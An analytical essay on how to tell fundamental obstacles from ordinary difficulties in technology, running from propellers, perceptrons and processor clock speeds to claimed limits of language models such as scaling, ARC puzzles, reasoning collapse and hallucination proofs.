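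Engineers can sometimes see that an approach will fail while it is still working well. The historian Edward Constant, who studied the origins of the turbojet, called this a presumptive anomaly. He used the term for cases where the existing technology works, but scientific knowledge implies that it will perform badly under some future conditions or that a radically different system would do much better.

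The existing technology, in this case, was the piston engine and propeller. A propeller's tip moves forward with the aircraft and round with the shaft, so its speed through the air is

tip speed = √(*v*² + (π*nd*)²)

where *v* is the aircraft's speed, *n* the number of turns per second and *d* the propeller's diameter. A three-metre propeller turning 1,400 times a minute carries its tips round at 220 metres per second. On an aircraft flying at 150 metres per second, the tips move at 266. At 220 they move at 311, which is faster than sound at high altitude (about 300), although the aircraft is flying at less than three quarters of the speed of sound. Drag on the blades rises steeply near that speed, and the propeller wastes much of the engine's power. The aircraft also needs far more power to begin with, because air resistance grows roughly with the square of speed and the power to overcome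 it with the cube.

According to *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery*, Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany saw that high-speed flight would require a replacement for the propeller. Each ran a jet engine in 1937. Propeller aircraft were still setting speed records, so a chart of airspeeds at the time would have shown continued progress. The solution was a new basic principle, thrust from a steady flow of air through a gas turbine, and jet engines replaced propellers at high speeds.

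Such predictions depend on their assumptions. In 1923 the American physicist Edgar Buckingham calculated that a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller engine at 250 miles per hour, and concluded that jets had no practical future. He wrongly assumed that aircraft would not fly much faster. The case against the propeller also had exceptions, such as the Soviet Tu-95 bomber, which first flew in 1952 and can reach about 560 miles per hour with large, slowly turning propellers, though gas turbines drive them.

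### Repairs, patience and the price of waiting

Calculations as clear as the one about propeller tips are rare. More often, an approach keeps failing and its supporters keep repairing it. In 1970, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge these repairs. He described a research programme as having a hard core that its supporters refuse to give up and a protective belt of assumptions that they will change when a prediction fails. He called a programme progressive if these changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain each failure after it has happened.

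Astronomers twice tried to reconcile Newton's theory of gravity with observations by proposing unseen matter, and only the first attempt worked. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that spot. In 1859 he reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, and again proposed unseen matter, this time nearer the sun. Astronomers looked for it for decades without success. In 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy by replacing Newton's law. Because both proposals were of the same kind, nobody could have known from the second proposal alone that it would fail.

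Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's standard can't be used to decide when to abandon a programme unless it comes with a time limit. A degenerating programme can recover, so if it is reasonable to wait ten years, it is reasonable to wait eleven. But a fixed limit would be arbitrary and would have ended some good programmes. For example, in 1815 William Prout suggested that the weight of every atom is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's atomic weight of about 35.5 seemed to refute him for roughly a century, until researchers discovered that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37.

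Lakatos conceded that researchers may rationally stay with a degenerating programme if they admit its poor record. He also thought that journals and foundations could rightly reject its papers and grant applications. Feyerabend was right that this still doesn't tell anyone when to give up on a programme.

In 1977 Larry Laudan made the question easier by separating accepting an approach from pursuing it. Accepting an approach means relying on it as the best available, which should depend on how many problems it has solved. Pursuing it means working on it, which can make sense even if it is far behind, as long as it has recently been solving problems quickly. For example, the jet engines in Germany's wartime fighters wore out after about 25 hours of running, so an airline was sensible to order propeller aircraft in 1945. A government was also sensible to fund jet research that year, and the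 first jet airliner entered service in 1952.

Given that distinction, the time limit that Feyerabend found missing depends partly on how much an approach costs to pursue. Three researchers cost little, so it can be worth keeping them on an approach with a one-in-twenty chance of a large success, while building a factory requires much better odds. But anyone who applies Laudan's rule for pursuit has to measure the approach's rate of progress first.

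### From criteria to tests

The first questions to ask about an obstacle are what change would remove it and whether the approach would survive that change. The answers are of little use unless supporters have written down beforehand which ideas they consider essential to the approach. Otherwise, they can call any change a detail after it is made, while critics say it amounts to abandoning the approach.

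Engineers can apply a version of Lakatos's standard by checking whether a repair also fixes failures that nobody had in mind when making it. To test this, a team can collect 100 failures of the same general kind, set 50 aside, and repair the system using only the other 50. If the repaired system then handles 40 of the 50 set aside, the repair generalises. If it handles only three, the team is patching cases one by one and should expect to continue as long as new cases turn up.

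When independent versions of a system fail in the same way, bugs are a less likely explanation. The versions should have different programmers, code and equipment, since any part they share could cause the failure in all of them. Dreyfus cited three mediocre chess programs from different groups, which made bugs less likely to explain all three. But every group had a slow computer, which could also have been the cause.

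Sometimes researchers can measure how fast errors fall as they put in more effort. In many fields the relation is close to a power law:

error = *k* × effort^(−*a*)

Halving the error then takes 2^(1/*a*) times the effort, so a modest difference in the exponent *a* has an enormous effect on the cost.

| Exponent | Effort needed to halve the error | Effort needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 10 times |
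| −0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| −0.25 | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

With an exponent of −0.1, a team that doubles its staff will hardly notice a difference, but that doesn't make the obstacle fundamental. If effort means computation and its price halves every two years, then in twenty years 1,024 times as much computation will cost no more than the original amount does now. The tenfold cut would take 66 years, which is longer than most sponsors would wait.

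The clearest sign of a fundamental obstacle would be an error that stops falling at some level above zero, but this is hard to see early. For example, suppose two methods both start with an error of 20%. The first method's error falls with effort at an exponent of −0.1. The second method's error can never get below 10%, and the part above 10% falls at an exponent of −0.23. Both methods reach 15.9% after a tenfold increase in effort. After a hundredfold increase they are at 12.6% and 13.5%, and noise could easily hide that difference. The difference becomes plain only after a millionfold increase, when the errors are 5.0% and 10.4%.

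How much a failure shows also depends on how hard people tried. An observer might begin by giving a 30% chance that an obstacle is fundamental. A serious, well-funded project then fails. Perhaps such a project would fail 90% of the time if the obstacle were fundamental (the remaining 10% allows for a lucky way round it on the particular task) and 50% of the time if it were ordinary. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the obstacle is fundamental becomes

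(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.27 / 0.62 ≈ 44%

A small, hurried project would probably have failed in either case, say 95% of the time with a fundamental obstacle and 90% with an ordinary one. Its failure raises the estimate only to

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.285 / 0.915 ≈ 31%

Ten such failures, all independent, would raise the probability to only 42%, less than the single serious failure would. Three independent serious failures would raise it to 71%. This is the arithmetic behind Papert's complaint that Dreyfus relied on very small experiments. The likelihoods are guesses, and observers will disagree about them.

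All these tests look better than they are when applied to old cases, because everyone knows how those cases ended. It is fairer to ask what someone could have concluded at the time.

### What the perceptron theorems covered

Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. A neural network is a machine made of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. The basic perceptron computes many small features of a picture, multiplies each by a weight, and answers yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. A simple training procedure is guaranteed to find suitable weights if they exist.

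In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron cannot do some simple-sounding tasks if each of its features can depend on only a limited number of points in a picture. To tell whether the number of dark points is odd, at least one feature has to depend on every point in the picture. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, individual features have to depend on more points as the picture grows.

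The smallest case takes only a few lines. Let a picture have two points, with weights *p* and *q* and a threshold *t*, and let each feature see one point. The machine should answer yes if exactly one point is dark. The weights then have to satisfy

0 ≤ *t*, *p* > *t*, *q* > *t*, *p* + *q* ≤ *t*

The second and third conditions give *p* + *q* > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *p* + *q* > *t*, which contradicts the last condition. No amount of data, money or computing power can remove this contradiction, so the obstacle is fundamental for a machine of this design.

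Adding one unit between the features and the answer removes the obstacle. The new unit switches on only if both points are dark, and it has a weight of −2. Each point has a weight of 1, and the threshold is ½. The sum is 0 with no dark points, 1 with one, and 0 with two, so the machine gives the right answer in every case. Researchers already knew in 1969 that networks with intermediate layers could solve problems like this, but they lacked a reliable way to train the intermediate units.

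In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert wrote that, in their intuitive judgment, extending perceptrons to many layers would be "sterile". They had no theorem showing this, and they called confirming or rejecting the judgment an important research problem. Many readers nevertheless remembered the book as a proof that neural networks could not work.

The first test would have caught this misreading. Rosenblatt's supporters cared about simple units and learning from examples, and adding a layer keeps both. The theorems therefore ruled out one design but not the approach. The failure to train deeper networks was also weak evidence of a fundamental obstacle, because few people had tried and their computers had very little power.

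In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train the intermediate units. This method calculates how much each weight contributed to the final error and adjusts it accordingly. It requires units that respond smoothly instead of switching abruptly at a threshold, which is another change that researchers could make without abandoning the approach. Paul Werbos had described a version of the method in 1974, but few people noticed. American research on neural networks had shrunk in the 1970s, and many people have blamed *Perceptrons* for that.

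Minsky and Papert defended their book in an expanded edition in 1988. They wrote that progress had almost stopped before the book first appeared, for lack of basic theory, so it had not interrupted a promising line of work. They also thought that the new successes came from small problems and might not carry over to large ones. They had a point about the history, because enthusiasm for perceptrons was fading before 1969. Their theorems also remain true of the machines they described, but their doubts about scale turned out to be wrong, since today's language models are very large layered networks trained by backpropagation.

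The episode is awkward for Papert because in his memo, a year before the book, he had accused Dreyfus of collecting difficulties that researchers reported for particular programs and declaring them "absolute obstacles for all possible programs". The conjecture about many layers was more carefully worded, but it extended a result about one design to a wider class in much the same way. In a 1988 essay, Papert admitted that some hostility had gone into the research behind the book.

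### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel's argument against automatic translation also came from an insider. He had been the first person to work on machine translation full time, and in 1960 he published what he called a demonstration that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible. His example was a short story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. One sentence reads "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that the pen is a child's playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Neither grammar nor a dictionary supplies that fact. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program would choose the right meaning. He argued that a computer would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and he dismissed this idea as a fantasy because the facts people know are in a sense infinite in number.

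The argument was a strong objection to the translation programs of 1960, which relied on dictionaries and handwritten rules. A programmer could add a rule that "in the pen" refers to an enclosure, but it would fail on "The ink was in the pen." Another rule for ink would fail on other liquids, or on a bottle of ink in a playpen. The second test counts heavily against repairs that accumulate case by case like this. In 1984, an American project called Cyc began entering common knowledge into a computer by hand. After decades of work and millions of entries, it had not given computers a general grasp of everyday facts.

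The weak step was the claim that the number of relevant facts is infinite. Dreyfus argued similarly that in betting on horses a further fact may always turn out to matter, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. Papert thought the claim intolerably vague and doubted that anyone could continue such a list for ever. He agreed that a machine would need a great deal of knowledge to make sense of what it saw, "not to infinity but perhaps beyond the bounds" of one programmer with one computer. If so, the obstacle would be a shortage of money and people rather than a Turing barrier.

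Neither man described the eventual solution. Language models learn enough about boxes and pens from their training text to translate the sentence correctly, so nobody had to write the encyclopedia. The sentence is too famous to be a good test, since the training text probably includes discussions of it. "The plane was in the toolbox" would be a better test, because a translator into German has to choose between the word for an aircraft and the word for a carpenter's tool.

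The change that removed the obstacle replaced handwritten rules but kept the goal of automatic translation. Bar-Hillel was right to think that gradual improvements to the programs of his time would not achieve that goal. He was wrong about feasibility because he assumed, without arguing for it, that people would have to enter the knowledge by hand.

### Why processors stopped getting faster clocks

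A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it performs per second. Intel's fastest Pentium ran at 100 megahertz (million steps per second) in early 1994. By late 2004, Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz (billion steps per second), a 38-fold increase. Twenty years later, the fastest processors for personal computers ran at about 6 gigahertz.

Heat stopped the increase. The power a transistor uses as it switches is roughly

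power = capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how shrinking a transistor changes its speed and power. If engineers reduce each dimension and the voltage to 0.7 of their former values, the capacitance also falls to 0.7, and the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor then falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. The transistor's area also halves, so each square millimetre gives off as much heat as before. If the voltage isn't reduced, power per transistor stays about the same, and each square millimetre gives off about twice as much heat.

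By the early 2000s engineers could hardly lower the voltage any further. A lower supply voltage requires a transistor that switches on at a lower voltage, and such a transistor leaks more current when it is off. At room temperature, each 60-millivolt reduction in the switching voltage increases the leakage tenfold, even in an ideal transistor of the usual type. This is due to the random thermal motion of electrons, so no improvement in manufacturing can change it. Dennard's paper had already noted that this property would not scale with the rest. It was a presumptive anomaly known thirty years in advance, but it made little difference for most of that time because engineers still had so much room to lower the voltage.

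Someone applying the tests in 2005 would have had good reason to call heat a fundamental obstacle to speeding up processors by raising their clock speeds. The whole industry had put enormous effort into this approach. Intel had once expected the Pentium 4's design to reach 10 gigahertz, but in 2004 it cancelled a 4-gigahertz version. AMD and IBM ran into the same trouble with different designs and factories. Hobbyists have run processors at more than 8 gigahertz by cooling them with liquid nitrogen, as one would expect if heat is the limit.

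Chipmakers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. The number of transistors kept growing, so density did not stall in 2004, but progress slowed severely for anyone running one long calculation that could not be split up. If even a tenth of a job has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Extreme-ultraviolet lithography looked no better than the 10-gigahertz processor if judged only by missed deadlines. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and a shorter wavelength allows finer lines. From the early 2000s their best machines used a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and they planned to move to 13.5. Hiroo Kinoshita and his colleagues in Japan had made the first images with light of this general kind in the mid-1980s. The industry hoped to use the method in factories by the mid-2000s, but large-scale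 production began only in 2018 and 2019.

Air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet light, so a machine that uses it to print chips has to work in a vacuum, with mirrors in place of lenses. Each mirror reflects at most about 70% of the light, which leaves about 2% after eleven reflections (0.7¹¹). The light source therefore has to be very powerful. It works by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. A factory needed about 250 watts of usable light to print wafers fast enough to pay for the machine, and in 2011 the sources delivered about 10 watts.

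The third test would have misled an observer at that point. Several companies had built sources of different designs, using xenon or tin and electrical discharges or lasers, and all the sources had fallen far short. By that test, failure across so many independent versions suggests a fundamental obstacle.

The other evidence suggested an ordinary difficulty. More power would remove the obstacle, and getting it required no change to the wavelength, mirrors or vacuum. Engineers could also improve the whole process by hitting each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into glowing plasma. Usable power doubled about every 16 months from 2011 to 2017, when the Dutch manufacturer ASML announced 250 watts. An observer in 2013 or 2014 who checked the wattage year by year could have seen that the sources were improving fast, even though every promised date had passed.

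Money was a large part of the difficulty. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC committed about €1.4 billion to ASML's research, which ASML had not wanted to fund alone. Papert would have called the funding problem an economic barrier, and the three customers removed it because they expected to need the machines.

A rival method, which used light with a wavelength of 157 nanometres, had looked much easier because it could still use lenses. Ordinary lens glass absorbs too much light at that wavelength, so the lenses had to be made of calcium fluoride. In 2001 physicists found that the crystal bends 157-nanometre light by different amounts depending on the light's polarisation, which blurs the image. Lens makers had ways to compensate, but engineers then found they could get finer lines from the old 193-nanometre machines by putting water between the lens and the wafer, and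 Intel dropped the 157-nanometre method in 2003. Its difficulties may well have been ordinary ones, but nobody found out, because the improvement to the older machines had made further work on it not worth funding.

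## Obstacles claimed for language models since 2022

Critics of language models have named obstacles as confidently as Bar-Hillel did, and enough time has passed to check four of their claims. Judging these claims requires knowing what the builders of language models would not give up. They would hardly give up the idea that a neural network should learn its abilities instead of following handwritten rules, or that it should get most of its knowledge by predicting text. They could change the network's size, the length of its reasoning or the software around it without abandoning the approach.

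### Scaling runs out

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was perhaps already approaching diminishing returns. He challenged the "scaling laws" that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020. They found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as a power of the computing used to train it. The exponent is about −0.05, so ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11%.

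Marcus objected that these scaling laws were only observations, which could stop holding as Moore's law arguably had. He also argued that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, so the loss could keep falling without the models improving in the ways people care about. He cited tests of models larger than GPT-3 in which extra size did little to improve truthfulness, reasoning or common sense. GPT-3 itself had written "You are now dead" when continuing a story about someone who drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it.

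His evidence on reasoning was soon out of date. Less than a month after the essay, Google reported that its much larger model PaLM solved 58% of a set of school mathematics problems when the prompt showed it how to write out its steps. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained specially for those problems.

The claim returned in a stronger form in November 2024. The Information and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than people inside the company had hoped, and that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and stopped offering it to outside programmers less than five months later.

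One possible cause was a shortage of text. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public text written by people comes to about 300 trillion tokens. A standard rule for spending a computing budget is to increase a model's size and its training text in the same proportion. The amount of calculation is proportional to size times text, so if computing grows fourfold each year, the text has to double. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and doubling that every year uses up the supply after

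log₂(300 / 15) ≈ 4.3 years

or some time in 2028. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that going over the same text up to four times works almost as well as using new text, which would put the date off by two years.

In its report of 10 November 2026, Stanford's AI100 panel thought that the limits on scaling were shifting the frontier towards longer reasoning (Smith 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). Constantin adds that the panel expects the next phase to rely on smarter algorithms and smaller models. The panel did not forecast a stall, and concluded that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.

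Twelve days later, OpenAI published the first direct evidence from a leading company. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the "log-perplexity" of its models after pretraining, measured on data that OpenAI had kept out of training. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The quantity is another name for the loss:

log-perplexity = average of −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

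Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began answering long-standing questions in mathematics. If these values use natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The total fall in the first period was roughly 0.08, about the same as in the single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. So pretraining progress at OpenAI had become very slow, as the reports of November 2024 suggested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also finds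 little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and attributes the gains of those years to later stages of training and to reasoning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, is right about 2026, but by writing "still" he overlooks about three years in which progress in pretraining was nearly flat.

The acceleration calls for some caution. Mowshowitz reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the test data, which come from OpenAI's own codebase. If OpenAI's newer models have trained on more code of a similar kind, their loss on this test could fall faster than their loss on text in general. The steep part of the curve also covers only about nine months.

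If the figures are sound, the slowdown in pretraining was an ordinary difficulty, which OpenAI overcame without giving up neural networks or the prediction of text. OpenAI credits the recovery mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, only partly to the automation of research. Its president, Greg Brockman, told an interviewer that a pretraining run code-named Spud had brought together about two years of research, according to R&D World.

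It is still unclear whether a shortage of text will hold back language models. Stanford HAI found in 2026 that synthetic data, which models generate, had not replaced real data in pretraining. The leading companies have stopped reporting the size of their models, so outsiders can't easily work out how close these companies are to using all the text there is.

### Models cannot handle novel puzzles

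François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling each enclosed area with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet held that language models retrieve patterns they have memorised and can't adapt to a problem unlike those in their training data. He thought the industry's focus on them was a detour, and said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

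For several years the results supported him. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024, although pretraining had grown enormously. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% with six chains of reasoning per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, confirmed the scores. OpenAI had trained this o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, which may have helped. The version it released four months later scored only 53% at its medium setting, though that was still about ten times GPT-4o's score.

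Six months before o3, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research (not the Greenblatt who wrote Mac Hack) got GPT-4o to solve 50% of a public set of puzzles without retraining it. He had the model write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle, ran them, and kept those that reproduced the example pairs. GPT-4o evidently had more of the necessary ability than its 5% score suggested, but showing it required many attempts and a way to check them.

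ARC Prize has since published two harder tests. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses grids again, but each puzzle combines several rules or makes a rule depend on context. At least two people in a test group solved each puzzle within two attempts. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people.

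To play a game, a language model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the screen, passes on its actions and controls how much of the earlier play it can still see. ARC Prize tests models with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its developer's features for managing memory.

| Test | First results | Later result |
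|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0%, GPT-3 (2020) | 98%, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 3%, o3 (spring 2025) | 84.6%, Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 (spring 2026) | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | | 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |

The same model got the last two scores on the same day, so the 37-point difference comes from the software around the model. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the score to compare with earlier ones, such as the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 got in July. Using 99.9% instead would make the gain from six weeks of research look more than twice as large as it was.

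High scores on grid puzzles may be weaker evidence that a system can handle novelty than Chollet intended. A Samsung researcher trained a network with only seven million parameters (adjustable numbers) on such puzzles and very little else. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2025, though it can't hold a conversation. The same year, ARC Prize noticed that a Gemini model's reasoning used the test's standard number code for colours, although the code wasn't in the prompt. The model must have been trained on many ARC puzzles, so the format was familiar even if each rule was new.

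Chollet found a real limit of models that answer immediately, and larger pretraining barely helped. Language models as a class overcame it by reasoning longer and making repeated attempts, so for them it was an ordinary difficulty.

His wider claim, that they can't cope with unfamiliar kinds of problem, is harder to settle. At the launch of each new version of the test, the best models have scored almost zero on tasks that ordinary people manage. But ARC Prize chooses tasks that current models fail, which partly explains the low scores. Scores have also recovered faster on newer versions. Recovery took more than four years on the first test and about eleven months on the second, and on the third the best score passed 60% within six months.

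### Reasoning collapses with complexity

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof that reasoning models do not reason. The researchers used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time, rather than ordinary mathematics tests, because models might have seen the answers to those tests. In the best known puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023.

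The study compared reasoning models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, with similar models that answered directly. The direct models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds failed every time. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their token limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Claude could make about a hundred correct moves in that puzzle, but only about five in one where pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom.

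Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as his co-author, answered within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He later said that he had meant the paper as a joke and that it contained mistakes. Two of its objections still deserved an answer: that the models had run out of room to write down the moves, and that some of the river puzzles had no solution.

The objection that the models ran out of room explains only their failures on the largest towers. Writing a move takes about 10 tokens, and the models could write up to 64,000, so the largest tower whose solution would fit has 12 disks and takes 4,095 moves. But the models began to fail at around 8 to 10 disks, where a full solution takes about 2,500 to 10,000 tokens.

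The objection about the river puzzles is correct. Under the rules, a boat that holds three can't bring six or more pairs across, yet Apple counted the models' failure to do so as a failure of reasoning.

A Spanish group led by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela confirmed this division when it repeated both experiments in July 2025. The models it tested still struggled at around 8 disks even when they could work in stages, so the output limit did not fully explain the failures. When the river puzzles were all solvable, the models had little trouble with more than 100 pairs.

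Some of the collapse comes from the all-or-nothing scoring. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 31 moves 97% of the time, but 1,023 moves only 36% of the time. At 99% per move, its chance of completing 1,023 is about 1 in 30,000. The score drops sharply as the number of moves grows, even though the model is no worse at any single move. The scoring does not explain Apple's other finding, that the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

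In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant, a technology company, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which needs 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They used a small model that does not produce long reasoning. Each call to it dealt with one move, and several calls voted on that move until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. If each call is right with probability *p*, the calls err independently and they all make the same mistake when they err, the chance that the wrong move wins is

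1 / (1 + (*p* / (1 − *p*))ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the chance of error on each move is about one in a million, so the chance of completing the whole puzzle is 34%. A lead of four raises it to 99%. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves, so their result shows that models can reliably carry out a very long procedure, but not whether a model could have organised the work.

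Models can also write a short program that prints all the moves, as Lawsen pointed out. Most people would do the same if they had to list a thousand moves. By late 2026 the longest arguments AI had produced were in mathematics, where a program checks every step. thezvi reports that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, written in the proof-checking language Lean, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

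Apple's observation about the Tower of Hanoi was sound, because the models of 2025 lost track of long procedures. This was an ordinary difficulty, since voting, dividing the task into steps and outside checking all reduce it without changing the model. Excluding the impossible river crossings, which came from one of the study's four puzzles, weakens the evidence for a general collapse of reasoning.

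### Proofs that language models must fail

Some critics say they have proved that language models will always make things up. A proof would be stronger evidence than any number of failed tests, as it was for the perceptron, but it applies only to systems that meet its assumptions.

In *Hallucination Stations* (July 2025), Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka argue that language models are limited by the amount of calculation they can do. A transformer processing *N* tokens performs roughly *N*²*d* operations, where *d* is the width of the network, whether the question is easy or hard. Some tasks need more, such as those that take a number of steps proportional to *n*³, where *n* is the size of the task. If a short prompt contains such a task, the model can't have done the calculation, so the Sikkas conclude that it must hallucinate, meaning that it will state something false as though it were true.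 They also argue that one model can't reliably check another's answer to such a task.

One of the paper's examples does not fit its argument. Multiplying two *n* by *n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ multiplications by the usual method. But a prompt that contains both tables is at least 2*n*² tokens long, and the model performs at least the square of that, 4*n*⁴ operations, to process it. For *n* = 100, the task needs a million multiplications, and the model performs at least 400 million operations on the prompt alone. It may still get the answer wrong, but a lack of operations would not be the reason. The argument works better for tasks that are short to describe but take an enormous number of operations, such as listing every possible sequence of 50 letters.

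The more important assumption, that the amount of work stays fixed, fails when a model reasons in writing before it answers. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning runs its calculation about 10,000 times, and it can write more for a harder question. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that an idealised transformer can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length), provided the length of its reasoning can also grow polynomially.

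The Sikkas reply, correctly, that real models write far fewer tokens than the hardest tasks would need, but this makes the limit depend on how much computation is used. Calling the model repeatedly adds computation, and a tool such as a calculator does the computation outside the model. Vishal Sikka himself told Wired in January 2026 that developers can overcome the limit by building components around a language model.

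Some tasks will always be too large for any machine to finish in the time available. A system does not have to invent answers to them, because it could reply that the calculation is too long.

Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli proved a more general theorem in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). They number all possible language models and all possible questions. They then define the "correct" answer to question 1 as something model 1 does not output, the correct answer to question 2 as something neither model 1 nor model 2 outputs, and so on. Each model is therefore wrong on the question with its own number and on every later one. The paper calls any answer that differs from the correct one a hallucination, so every model hallucinates infinitely often.

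The proof is valid, but it applies to every computer program that answers questions, including a pocket calculator. Its correct answers are unrelated to facts about the world, because they are constructed so that the models get them wrong. Even "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it is the answer defined as correct. Like Papert's example of the predicate calculus, the limit is absolute but matters only to someone who wants a machine to be right about everything.

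A third argument is more relevant to real models. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala considered facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people, which a model can know only if it has read them. They showed that a calibrated model, one that is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%, will invent such facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, a calibrated model that always names a date will be wrong at least roughly a fifth of the time.

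In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues drew a practical conclusion from this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a developer who wants high scores will train a model to guess. They proposed deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence that the examiner wants. Someone who is right with probability *p* can then expect to gain by answering only if

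*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*) > 0

which holds exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a mistake costs three points, and a model that is only 60% sure does better to say so.

Abstaining greatly reduces the number of wrong answers in practice. On OpenAI's test of obscure facts, its model o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. It gave about as many correct answers as o4-mini but only about a third as many wrong ones.

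These theorems describe fundamental obstacles only for systems that must answer every question, or must answer without help and within a fixed amount of calculation. Developers don't have to build language models that way. They still have to reduce false statements while keeping the models useful, since a model that avoids false statements by declining half of all questions is often no help. On the evidence so far, this is an ordinary difficulty rather than a fundamental obstacle.

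### Whether the approach overcame its obstacles or gave way to another

The model that Marcus criticised in 2022 predicted text and answered immediately. Its successors also learn from attempts to solve problems, reason at length before answering and use other programs. The critics were right about the earlier approach if these additions amount to a new one.

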